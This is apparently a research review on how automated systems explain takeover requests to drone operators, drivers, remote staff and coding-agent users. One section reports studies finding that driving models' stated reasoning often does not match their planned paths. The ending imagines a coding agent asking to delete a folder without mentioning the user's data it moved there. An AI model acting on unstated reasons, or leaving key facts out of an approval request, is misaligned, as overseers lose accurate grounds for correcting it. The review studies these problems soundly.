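Results from nuclear power plants are more mixed. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments. In the first two, operators did better when they could see what the automation of individual components was doing. They did not benefit in the third, where the automation carried out whole procedures by itself and separate screens showed its activities.

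*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews these experiments and 16 other studies. According to the review, the plant operators were licensed professionals who reported better awareness when spoken feedback told them which equipment had failed and why. Feedback that only named the equipment made no difference. This matches the household robot result, but the plant operators rated their own awareness, and their ratings may partly reflect confidence.

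Operators with the separate screens even noticed fewer unusual readings in the plant, probably because they spent time watching the automation instead. A drone controller could have the same problem with a screen full of explanations next to the camera picture.

Three studies in the review found that people judged a system's proposals more accurately when they had more information about them. In one, people were better at both accepting correct proposals and rejecting wrong ones. This is relevant to robots and software agents that ask a person to approve a plan, because an explanation that only made people approve more plans would not help them reject wrong ones.

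Together with the drone and robot experiments, these results make it fairly likely that a good explanation helps remote operators make more accurate decisions. The improvement depends on whether the operator can work out the right action from the cause.

### Do remote operators respond faster?

In the drone experiment, people took about 3 seconds to choose an action with all three main versions of the request. The researchers started timing when the six options appeared, 10 seconds after the first beep. By then, participants had heard the whole request and had several seconds to think about it. The experiment therefore can't show whether an explanation would help someone act sooner, or whether listening to it would delay someone who could act at once.

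The same delay affects the test of shorter messages. Another group heard "Strong wind! High altitude!", which takes 2.1 seconds instead of 3.2. They didn't respond faster, but the options didn't appear any sooner for them, so the 1.1 seconds saved only lengthened the silence beforehand. They chose correctly slightly less often than people who heard full sentences, a difference that could be chance (p = .068). Gundappa and colleagues suggest that condensed messages may be harder to process.

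In the last version, each icon lit up only when the voice mentioned it. According to the paper's abstract, this slowed responses, but neither the slowdown (p = .063) nor a small drop in accuracy was statistically significant. Since people saw the highlights for less time, there is no reason to prefer this version.

Only 3 percent of answers in the three main groups were missing because people ran out of time. Gundappa and colleagues think the 7 seconds allowed for choosing could be cut to 5. That seems reasonable for people who have been watching the drone all along, as these participants had, but someone who was doing something else might need the extra time.

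The navigators took longer to understand the ship's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning, which was the clearest effect on their speed. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise care with this kind of information when time is short. Das and colleagues report no response times, and Robb's study has no comparison group.

The 2022 review reports mixed results on how information affects response time. Drone operators started evasive manoeuvres sooner when they had more information about the drone, and nuclear operators responded faster to faults when the information was next to the component it described. In one study, people who controlled several unmanned vehicles took longer to respond to proposed plans that came with more information, while another study found little effect on response time.

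These differences may arise because an explanation saves time when it replaces a search but slows the operator down when it adds something to read. For example, a highlighted wind reading could save the controller from checking ten icons, whereas an account of how the drone chose its route would give them more to read. This is an interpretation of a few very different experiments, none of which tested it directly.

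### Explaining the past and the future

According to the DFG, the Saarland University project that includes the drone experiment plans a physical lab representing a control centre for several drones. The project's aim of explaining the past and the future fits what practitioners ask for. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (2026), which draws on work with Danish and Spanish emergency services, reports that these services want drones that need little help but are transparent and easy to learn.

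In the second part of their study, Knieriemen and colleagues asked eight pilots to design alerts for critical situations in a control room, using a printed interface that showed several camera pictures and a map. The pilots combined visual signals, such as coloured frames and text, with sounds such as beeps, and rarely chose vibration. These designs reflect the preferences of a few pilots. Nobody had to respond to the alerts, so the study doesn't show whether they would work.

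Other experiments suggest that information about the past or the future sometimes helps. In the 2022 review, drone operators had better awareness when they could see where the drone had flown, where it was or where it was going. But when a robot that already explained its turns ("I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left") also stated what it expected to achieve, people's awareness didn't improve. Presumably they could already guess that it was trying to avoid the obstacle.

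So for the drone in the wind, a line showing where it is drifting is more promising than a sentence explaining that drifting is dangerous.

A controller supervising several drones can't watch all of them, so information about the past and the future would be more valuable than with one drone. The controller would also have less time to take it in. Participants in the Saarland experiment had one drone and nothing else to do, which was probably easier than supervising several.

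### Would trained operators benefit as much?

Twelve of the 17 studies in the 2022 review used people without professional experience of the task, mostly students and members of the public. Gundappa and Das also tested novices, so the size of their results may not hold for professionals.

Explanations might help trained pilots more or less than they helped novices. A licensed pilot may already notice that wind is the problem, so hearing about it would add little. Professionals might also have less room to improve than the novices, whose overall accuracy with beeps was about 50 percent. But a pilot who knows how a drone handles with a broken propeller is less likely to try to land where there is no room, so the explanation might be more useful to them in the scenarios where it misled novices.

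The wording may also need to change with the operator's experience. A novice has to be told that the drone can't land, while an expert might prefer to hear only "propeller two". The ship review describes spoken prompts that improved beginner navigators' awareness and decisions in a simulator. Experienced navigators could find the same prompts distracting.

The general finding that people benefit from knowing why something happened is more likely to carry over, since it also held for licensed plant operators and ship's navigators. But those experiments didn't compare a plain takeover request with one that gives a reason. Researchers could test this by repeating the drone experiment with licensed pilots who have another task, letting them act from the first beep, and deciding which scenarios to count before seeing the results.

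Many real operators are also between novices and professionals. Of the 55 pilots in Knieriemen's survey, 48 had a formal permit, but 25 flew only occasionally or seldom, and six had ever flown several drones at once. Thirty-six used their drones to find young deer in fields before the harvest. Someone who does that for a few weeks a year may know the rules and controls well but never have had to land a drone with a broken propeller.

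## How can an explanation make a takeover worse?

An explanation changes what the operator does, so it can harm as well as help. If the drone's message wrongly gives the mountain as the problem when it is actually the wind, an operator who was hesitating now has a reason to climb. Even a correct explanation can draw attention away from another danger, make the system seem more reliable than it is, or take up time the operator needs.

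### When the reason is wrong

An explanation can be wrong because a sensor misread the scene, for example by detecting a cyclist where there is a pedestrian. It can also be wrong when the system perceives the scene correctly but cites something in it that had nothing to do with the request. A driver may notice the first kind of error by looking up. A drone controller who is wrongly told that a mountain caused the request is less likely to notice the error, because the mountain really is there.

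*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) tested how errors in an automated car's explanations affect people's opinion of the car. In the study, 232 people watched videos of a car handling situations such as a flat tyre or a pedestrian stepping into the road. Each person saw nine scenes three times, with the same correct driving but a different explanation each time. One explanation was correct, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another gave the wrong reason (a cyclist), and the third also gave the wrong action ("Merging right").

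| | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

All the differences were significant. People rated the driving as worse even when only the words had changed, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues. This is a sensible inference, because a car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist may have a problem with its cameras. Confidence fell by almost another half point when the wrong action would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out.

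The experiment made errors unusually easy to notice. People had no other task, could check the explanation against what was on the screen, and also watched the same scene with the correct explanation. Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system. Someone who has just put down a tablet is probably more like those non-experts than like the people in Kaufman's experiment. People lose some trust in the system when they notice an error, but they can make the wrong manoeuvre if they miss it. Kaufman's experiment couldn't measure this because nobody had to take over.

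### When the reason isn't the one the car acted on

A language model can give a false reason for a takeover request as fluently as a true one, because it chooses words that plausibly follow one another. The person taking over therefore can't tell from the wording that the reason may be wrong. They would usually notice if a human colleague hesitated or said "I think", and they could see that a camera picture was blurred.

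Some newer driving systems, called *vision-language-action models*, take in camera pictures, write a sentence or more of reasoning, and then plan the car's path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the path depends on the reasoning. They edited a model's text, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", left the pictures alone, and measured how far the planned path moved. They then subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

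In two of the four models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text moved the paths only 3.26 percent as much as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler moved them 15.65 percent as much, so the paths depended on having some text but little on what it meant. Alpamayo-1.5 was the most sensitive to meaning, but the largest effect there was only 19.46 percent.

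The researchers also checked whether each car went in the direction its own text indicated. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset, and Alpamayo-1.5 in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected from a coin toss. This comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo because the researchers judged direction by which side the car ended up on. A car that nudges left around a truck on a road that bends right could still end up on the right.

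Editing AutoVLA's explanations hardly affected the path, so its good score doesn't mean they are faithful either. The model also receives driving instructions, which could determine both the explanations and the path.

In another test, Manalu and colleagues erased from the camera images the object that the text had mentioned. The new text no longer mentioned the object, but it didn't always match the new path. In one case, the text changed from nudging right to nudging left while the path stayed about the same. An operator who checked such an explanation against the road could find every object it mentioned and still be wrong about what the car was doing.

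*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reaches a harsher conclusion about Alpamayo-1.5, that its reasoning had no measurable influence on its path. The two studies used different tests, so the size of the influence is uncertain, but both found that the camera pictures affected the path far more. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites a case in which small changes to the camera picture altered the actions of an earlier version, Alpamayo-R1, but not its stated reasons. The altered actions sometimes caused a collision.

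These studies examined manoeuvres, and none tested takeover requests. But if a model's text doesn't determine where the car goes, there is little reason to expect the text to identify why the car can't continue.

Researchers are trying several remedies:

- *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes its training text from the internal record of a rule-based planner, including its safety checks and scores. The text therefore reflects what determined that planner's path. A neural network that learns from these examples could still learn to write the text and plan the path separately.
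- *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training on about 100,000 driving scenarios, with a reward for accurate paths and another for reasoning that a second model, the critic, rates as faithful. The risk is that the first model learns what the critic likes.
- *Seeing Is Not Steering* checks each stated fact against the scene. This can catch a pedestrian who isn't there, but a true fact may still not be the cause.

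The safest way to explain a takeover request is to build the sentence from the condition that triggered it, as the logic-based drone system does. The message can also include the sensor reading, such as "Wind 15 metres per second, limit 12". If the system had given the mountain as the reason instead, including the distance ("Mountain 400 metres ahead") would give the controller a reason to doubt the message. But if the wind sensor is faulty, the message and the icon will show the same wrong number. To catch that error, the system needs a second source, such as how far the drone is drifting.

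### When a true reason hides another danger

An operator who hears about one hazard may stop looking for others. This could explain the landing errors in the drone experiment, though people may instead have noticed the obstacle and misunderstood the landing options.

A direct test would put a second hazard in the scene, leave it out of the message, and count how many people miss it with and without the explanation. Until someone runs this test, a reasonable precaution is to tell the person when an obvious response, such as landing, is unavailable. When the system has detected two dangers but has time to mention only one, it should mention the one that rules out more actions.

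Too many messages can have a similar effect by making people ignore all of them. Several participants in the study by Wiehr and colleagues found the long early explanation too much. Zhang, Hong and colleagues report a test of warning beeps with eight people, one of whom thought continuous beeping would make them indifferent to it. Participants made better decisions when the beeps came only in situations where earlier participants had tended to decide badly, but eight people are too few to show how large the benefit is.

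### When the operator trusts the system too much

Each correct explanation gives the operator a reason to check the next one less carefully. This saves time while the system is reliable, but the operator may accept a wrong explanation without checking it. Researchers have tried to prevent this excessive trust by showing operators how uncertain the system is.

*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 34 drivers in a simulator. While the car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph, the drivers searched for targets on a tablet. Fog, which makes a car's sensors less reliable, came and went. One group had a display with a stylised heartbeat that rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened. After about 20 minutes, in thick fog, the car requested a takeover 7 seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

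Drivers without the heartbeat trusted the car about as much in thick fog as in clear air and worked at the tablet task just as quickly, even though they could see the fog and the researchers had told them that the automation could fail. A general warning like this is therefore not enough training. Drivers with the heartbeat trusted the car less as the fog thickened and spent more time watching the road.

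| Average after the takeover request | With heartbeat | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| First driver input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |

Drivers with the display kept a significantly larger safety margin and steered significantly more gently, but they didn't respond significantly sooner. They also reported more effort, spent about 12 percent of their time before the request looking at the display, and solved fewer tablet tasks even in clear air. They particularly disliked having to keep checking the display.

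The experiment doesn't separate the effect of knowing about the uncertainty from the effect of being warned early. The heartbeat was at its maximum for the last 40 seconds before the request, so it also worked as an early warning. The heartbeat always matched the fog, so the experiment can't show what happens when a display shows low uncertainty and the system is wrong.

Two earlier studies also found benefits. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, found that a symbol for uncertainty, a schematic face, increased the time to collision when the automation failed. Drivers who saw the symbol also trusted the automation more. Kunze and colleagues report that Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) displayed the car's uncertainty as seven bars, and that drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer than those without them but took over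 faster. Kunze and colleagues add that earlier research hadn't examined how such displays affect workload.

A display that people can notice without looking straight at it might keep most of the benefit with less effort. In two online video studies by Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023), with 280 and 238 people, colour was the best way to show how uncertain a car's predictions were. A takeover request could also use colour, with a solid yellow highlight for a wind reading the system rates as reliable and a paler one for a doubtful reading. This would show the operator how carefully to check the reading, but they would still need to know what to check it against.

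### When the request becomes a recommendation

Some explanations include or imply a suggested action. "Mountain ahead," for example, sounds like advice to climb. An operator with little time may follow the suggestion without judging whether it is right.

In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), 54 people watched a simulated drive and pressed one of two keys after a spoken suggestion about avoiding a possible collision, overtaking or choosing a route. A voice had told them that the system was 90 percent accurate. When participants had half a second to decide, rather than 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, they followed collision suggestions more often, and in the other two tasks they more often chose the cautious option, such as not overtaking. One participant said there was only time to press what they heard.

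The researchers call such decisions irrational, but following the suggestion can be the best choice. In a separate survey, 315 people had rated the possible outcomes on a scale from −10 to 10, assuming the system was right. When it advised them to go ahead instead of avoiding a collision, going ahead scored 2.77 and avoiding scored 0.25. When it advised them to avoid, going ahead scored −3.96 and avoiding scored 5.57. If a system with accuracy *p* advises going ahead, the average value of each choice is therefore:

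- Going ahead: 2.77*p* − 3.96(1 − *p*)
- Avoiding: 0.25*p* + 5.57(1 − *p*)

Going ahead is the better choice only if *p* is above about 0.79. The driver should follow the advice at 90 percent accuracy, but at 60 percent they should avoid the possible collision whatever the system suggests.

Following advice becomes a problem when the system is less accurate than the operator thinks. This seems to have happened in the experiment. According to the paper, half of the suggestions in the timed trials were wrong, and participants got no feedback that could have shown them this. A stated confidence of 90 percent can therefore mislead people as badly as a false reason. Designers should test whether claims made with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time, particularly in the situations that lead to takeover requests.

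If the operator has time to judge, the request should give the reason before the suggestion so they can compare the two. When there is very little time, training is more promising. Operators could practise with requests that are occasionally wrong and find out afterward what they should have noticed. Matsuo's experiment suggests that drivers can learn a car's limits from repeated explanations, but it didn't test false explanations.

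### Is it safer to give no reason?

An operator who gets no reason for a takeover request usually assumes one. After hearing only a beep, the drone controller may blame the mountain, and a driver may suspect a malfunction. So a beep isn't necessarily safer than an explanation, even though a beep can't be false.

If the system gives no reason, the operator may guess the wrong one. That error is harder to find than a false message because nobody records the guess, while a false message leaves a record that an engineer can check and correct. On the other hand, people can probably abandon their own guess more easily than a reason that seems to come from a sensor. The experiments described here haven't compared wrong guesses with false messages.

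The system can also give a partial reason, such as "Drone unstable, check wind." This is less likely to be wrong than a full account of the cause, and it points the controller to a reading they can verify.

### How many errors are too many?

Designers need to know how much a correct explanation helps and how much a wrong one hurts. They can measure both in one experiment by running the same scenarios with a correct explanation, a wrong one or none, and counting how often people choose the wrong manoeuvre. Each participant should get only one wrong explanation, after several correct ones, because people who hear many wrong explanations will stop believing any of them.

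Let *e* be the share of explanations that are wrong. Let *n*, *c* and *w* be the shares of operators who choose the wrong manoeuvre with no explanation, a correct one and a wrong one. Explanations prevent more wrong manoeuvres than they cause if

(1 − *e*)(*n* − *c*) > *e*(*w* − *n*)

The left side is the gain from correct explanations, and the right side is the loss from wrong ones. The next table illustrates the calculation with invented figures. The first column continues the example of the drone in the wind, and the second is for a driver who can see the obstacle.

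| Operators who choose the wrong manoeuvre | Drone in the wind | Driver with obstacle in view |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 5% |
| Correct explanation | 10% | 3% |
| Wrong explanation | 95% | 25% |
| Mixture, with one explanation in nine wrong | 19% | 5.4% |
| Error rate at which the benefit disappears | 59% | 9% |

The best language model in the study by Feng and colleagues contradicted its data roughly one time in nine, although not every contradiction would lead to a wrong manoeuvre. With these invented figures, explanations from such a model would prevent about two-thirds of the controllers' mistakes but make the drivers slightly worse off. The controllers can tolerate many more errors in the explanations because they do so badly without them. Whether an error rate is acceptable therefore depends on how well people guess without an explanation.

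The drivers' result would also be much harder to confirm. By the standard used in the earlier crash example, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to detect an improvement from 5 to 3 percent.

The formula treats all wrong manoeuvres as equally serious, so a designer should give more weight to those that cause a crash. It also assumes that one wrong explanation doesn't affect the next request, but Kaufman's results suggest that people who notice an error will have less confidence in the system. Most importantly, *e* must be the error rate during takeover requests, which is probably higher than during normal operation, because a system often asks for help when its sensors are working badly or the situation is unlike anything in its training data.

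## What do systems in use tell the person they call on?

Carmakers have mostly chosen not to give a reason when a car asks the driver to take over, which avoids giving a wrong one. The few cars sold with Level 3 systems signal the request with lights, sounds and a tug on the seat belt, but their makers' documents don't show them naming the cause. The same cars can give quite informative explanations of why the system won't start driving.

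### The request in a Mercedes and a Honda

The fullest public description is Mercedes-Benz's *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement* (April 2024), an American owner's manual. DRIVE PILOT drives the car in heavy traffic on divided highways at up to 40 mph (65 km/h), while the driver may watch videos on the central display. Honda (2021) describes a similar system for traffic jams in Japan, which starts below about 30 km/h and returns control to the driver at about 50 km/h. The table compares what happens when each car asks the driver to take over. The Honda messages are translated from Japanese.

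| | Mercedes, 2024 | Honda, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | Pulsing red lights on the steering wheel and a repeated tone | Orange lights on the steering wheel, above the navigation screen and on the glove box, and a warning sound |
| Message | "Take full control of vehicle!" | "Please operate the vehicle. The traffic jam function has ended." |
| If the driver doesn't respond | Faster tones and a warning from the seat belt tensioner | A stronger sound, a tug on the seat belt and the message "Please drive yourself" |
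| If the driver still doesn't respond | A brief jolt of the brakes, then hazard lights and a stop | Hazard lights, horn and a stop, on the left if there is a hard shoulder |

The Mercedes waits at most ten seconds before it begins to stop. This wait differs somewhat from the time budget used in the experiments, because there may be nothing in the car's way when it ends, though a car that stops in a motorway lane is in some danger itself. At 65 km/h the car travels about 180 metres in ten seconds, and in a real traffic jam much less. Drivers in many of the simulator studies had to work out what was happening at 100 km/h or more, which is faster than either of these systems allows.

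Honda shows its message on the navigation screen as well as the instrument panel. The navigation screen is a good place for it because the driver may be watching television there. This fits the finding that drivers handle takeovers better when the warning comes from the device they are using. A driver looking at their own phone would still depend on the sound and seat belt alerts.

Honda's Japanese message starts with the instruction, but the English version, on the web page Honda's *Traffic Jam Pilot*, puts it second: "Traffic Jam Pilot is deactivated. Please begin operating the vehicle." A driver who reads only the first sentence will think the system is off, which isn't quite true yet. According to the same page, the system switches to ordinary driver assistance when the driver begins to operate the car. It then keeps helping with the distance to the car in front, so the driver also has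 to understand that they are taking back only part of the driving.

BMW Group's November 2023 press release, *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, mentions "visual and acoustic signals" and a controlled stop if the driver doesn't respond, but it doesn't give the wording of the takeover request.

### Twenty causes, one message

The American Mercedes-Benz manual lists 20 situations in which DRIVE PILOT may be unavailable, including tunnels, roadworks, bad weather, dirty sensors, a failed navigation system and pedestrians near the lane. If one arises while the system is driving, the system can ask the driver to take over at once. The manual's only explanation for the message "Take full control of vehicle!" is that the system has reached its limits, and it refers the reader back to the list.

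For many of these causes, the message is good enough. A driver who looks up and sees a tunnel knows why the car has given up, and would drive into the tunnel in the same way without being told. But there are at least three cases on the list where a few more words could change what the driver does:

- An ambulance is approaching with its siren on. The driver may have to make room for it, but it could be behind them, and they have just been told to look at the road ahead.
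- The navigation system has received a hazard warning. The hazard may be around a bend, and the driver should slow down before they can see it.
- The stability control has intervened. The road may be slippery, so the driver should steer and brake gently.

The message "Ambulance behind" would fit on the display. The car already has this information, since detecting the ambulance triggers the request. The car may identify other causes less reliably, but in this case a short reason would need no language model and hardly any extra reading time.

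Some causes are hard to guess even after a good look at the road. An undated British manual page from Mercedes-Benz adds that the system needs a suitable vehicle to follow, and that a vehicle can be unsuitable because it is too far away or too wide. A driver who sees an ordinary lorry ahead has no way of knowing that its width is the problem. Both manuals also warn that drivers may trigger a request themselves by steering, braking or accelerating, and that even moving the wheel by accident counts as intervening. A driver who bumped the wheel while reaching for a drink could easily conclude that the car was faulty.

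Mercedes gives its clearest explanations when the driver is already driving and nothing urgent depends on them. If the driver presses the button when DRIVE PILOT isn't available, a message on the display gives the reason, and some messages also explain how to fix the problem. One asks the driver to adjust the air conditioning because the windscreen has fogged up, and another says that the steering wheel and pedals must be within reach.

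Mercedes drivers may also get an explanation after they have taken over. The display then shows "DRIVE PILOT Off", which the manual's table of messages prints with three dots after it. The manual prints the same dots after "DRIVE PILOT Cannot Be Activated", so they probably stand for a reason that varies. An explanation at that point would be too late to help with the takeover in progress, but Matsuo's experiment suggests that explanations at about this time can teach drivers what the car can't do.

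In one of Honda's examples, a message tells the driver to steer because the road section that supports hands-off steering assistance is ending. This is a Level 2 function, so the driver should already have been watching the road. A driver who has been watching television while using the traffic jam function is told only that the function has ended. This usually matters little, because the driver can see that traffic is moving again. But the function also depends on satellite positioning and an accurate map, and the driver would not be able to see that either had been lost.

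### What drivers learn in advance

The Mercedes system warns the driver beforehand when possible, an approach that the evidence on early warnings supports. If the car predicts that something ahead will end the automated drive, it first shows a message while the lights on the wheel stay turquoise. As the car gets closer, the lights turn yellow and the display shows the remaining distance, also in yellow. Yellow means that the driver will have to take over soon, according to Mercedes-Benz's *Steering Wheel Light Information*, a short guide for owners. The red lights and the tone come only if the driver does nothing.

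This is a partial explanation. The driver learns that the cause is on the route and how far away it is, which rules out a sudden fault, but the manual doesn't show whether the message distinguishes a tunnel from the end of the approved road. Distance is also an awkward measure in a traffic jam. One kilometre takes 55 seconds at 65 km/h and six minutes at 10 km/h, so the driver has to estimate the remaining time from a changing speed. The car's estimate would be inexact too, but "about three minutes" would be easier to use when deciding whether to finish an email.

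A car can't warn the driver about a problem it doesn't detect. The American manual says that in rare cases DRIVE PILOT may not react when another road user touches the car, and so may not ask the driver to take over. The manual also tells drivers to take control if they notice an obvious irregularity or failure, which is a lot to expect when it allows them to play videos.

The manual's instructions for taking over are sensible. The driver should look at the road and get their bearings, then put their hands on the wheel, and only then steer, brake or accelerate. Experiments suggest that many drivers follow a different order. The car also accepts a button press on the steering wheel as a takeover, which shows that the driver has reacted but not that they have understood anything.

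### Can people still buy these cars?

Level 3 systems, which drive the car but can ask the driver to take over, are mostly not on offer, at least in Europe and the United States. Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu*, a Polish report from April 2026, reports that neither the refreshed BMW 7 Series nor the new Mercedes S-Class would offer Level 3. BMW's position was the same in late November, when *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported that the company blamed weak demand but was continuing development. Stellantis had shelved its own system before it reached the market, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a Chinese report from August.

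The American version of DRIVE PILOT shows why demand was low. Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that the system worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, and required a subscription of $2,500 a year on top of the hardware. A driver who can use it so rarely will get few takeover requests and little practice at responding to them.

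Mercedes is now promoting systems that need constant supervision. DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that the company's new highway assistant will work at up to 85 mph, more than twice DRIVE PILOT's limit in the US. With a supervised system, an explanation in the request should matter less, because the driver ought to have seen what happened, and knowing the system's limits beforehand matters more.

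New Level 3 cars are more likely to come from China. IT之家's *启境 CEO 刘嘉铭称 L3 是下一代智能汽车分水岭，并非 L2 简单升级* (2026) reports that two carmakers, Changan and BAIC, received conditional approval for Level 3 models in December 2025, and that an official said in October 2026 that a second round of approvals was under way. Carmakers already advertise Level 3 features that owners may not be allowed to use. Aito's new models have Level 3 equipment as standard, but that doesn't mean owners may use it on the road, according to unwire.hk's *賽力斯問界發布 L3 自動駕駛架構 「脫手脫眼」核心體驗須絕對安全* (2026). Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026) reports that Volkswagen's permit in the city of Hefei covers only testing. In the United States, General Motors plans to introduce an eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming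 to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026).

These companies still have time to decide what their requests will contain. The Mercedes and Honda designs are good at getting the driver's attention and escalating. A newcomer could copy that part, and the obvious thing to add is why the system is asking the driver to take over.

### What the law requires

UN Regulation No. 157 sets detailed rules for making a takeover request noticeable but does not require carmakers to explain it, so they have little legal reason to do so. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, in the countries that apply it. The request must show a picture of hands and a steering wheel, and the manufacturer may add explanatory text. The car must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds, and normally has to wait at least 10 seconds before it starts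 to bring itself to a stop.

The regulation does require the car's data recorder to store whether each request followed from a planned event, an unplanned event, a system failure or one of a few other causes. These categories are too broad to identify an ambulance as the reason, but they would at least let a driver distinguish a fault from the end of the motorway. Investigators can read the recorded cause after a crash, but the driver may not have seen it when asked to take over.

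The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also focuses on whether people can perceive the request and have enough time to respond. Once that time runs out, the driver is responsible for the driving again, whether or not they know why the car stopped. In 2025, the government aimed to bring the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027, and the detailed requirements could still go further than the Act.

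China's new mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles applies from 1 July 2027. IT之家's *问界汽车面向 L3 的研发和测试体系公开，实车测试里程达 1100 万公里* (2026) reports that these systems must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, and must pass track tests, road tests and a third-party inspection. Systems with clearer takeover requests could in principle score better on a test of overall safety, if the test counted what drivers do after taking over.

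The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an explanation, but it mostly leaves cars to separate legislation. For other systems that it classes as high-risk, Article 13 requires instructions for use and enough transparency for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output and stop it. A supplier could probably meet much of this with good documentation and training. Neither article specifically requires a system to give the cause of each request for help.

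### When the person isn't in the driver's seat

A car without a driver has to send its request to someone outside the car. According to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, Tesla said in October 2026 that customers' cars in the United States might drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only within its own robotaxi network and in the areas that network covers. Robotaxi companies employ remote staff for situations the car can't resolve. Waymo's cars, for example, can ask remote staff about a scene and stay in control of the driving while waiting for an answer.

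This makes the request closer to a robot's question than to "Take full control of vehicle!" A remote worker asked whether a lane is closed has a narrower job than a driver who must take over everything, but can still get it wrong. If the cones are outside the camera's view, the worker may confidently answer no to "Is this lane closed?" The request would be safer if it included the evidence that prompted it, such as a line of cones the car passed 50 metres earlier.

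Software agents depend even more on what happened earlier. Coding agents commonly ask for approval by showing the exact command they want to run, sometimes with a sentence about its purpose. The user can allow it once, allow similar commands from then on, or refuse. Showing the command has an advantage over describing it, because the command is exactly what will run. The stated purpose, like other reasons written by a language model, may be false.

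But an accurate command can still leave out what the user needs to know. Suppose an agent has been reorganising a project for two hours and asks to delete a folder called "temp". The name suggests that nothing important is inside. If the agent moved the user's only copy of some data there an hour ago, the command won't show it, and the user may not think to ask. To find that step, they would have to read through the agent's two hours of work.

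There is usually no deadline, so the agent could include that step and the user could take a minute to read it. But someone who has approved thirty harmless commands in a row has little reason to study the next one, and if they choose to allow similar commands, the agent stops asking about those at all. An agent that must ask often could keep routine requests to one line and save the longer explanation for actions the user can't undo.
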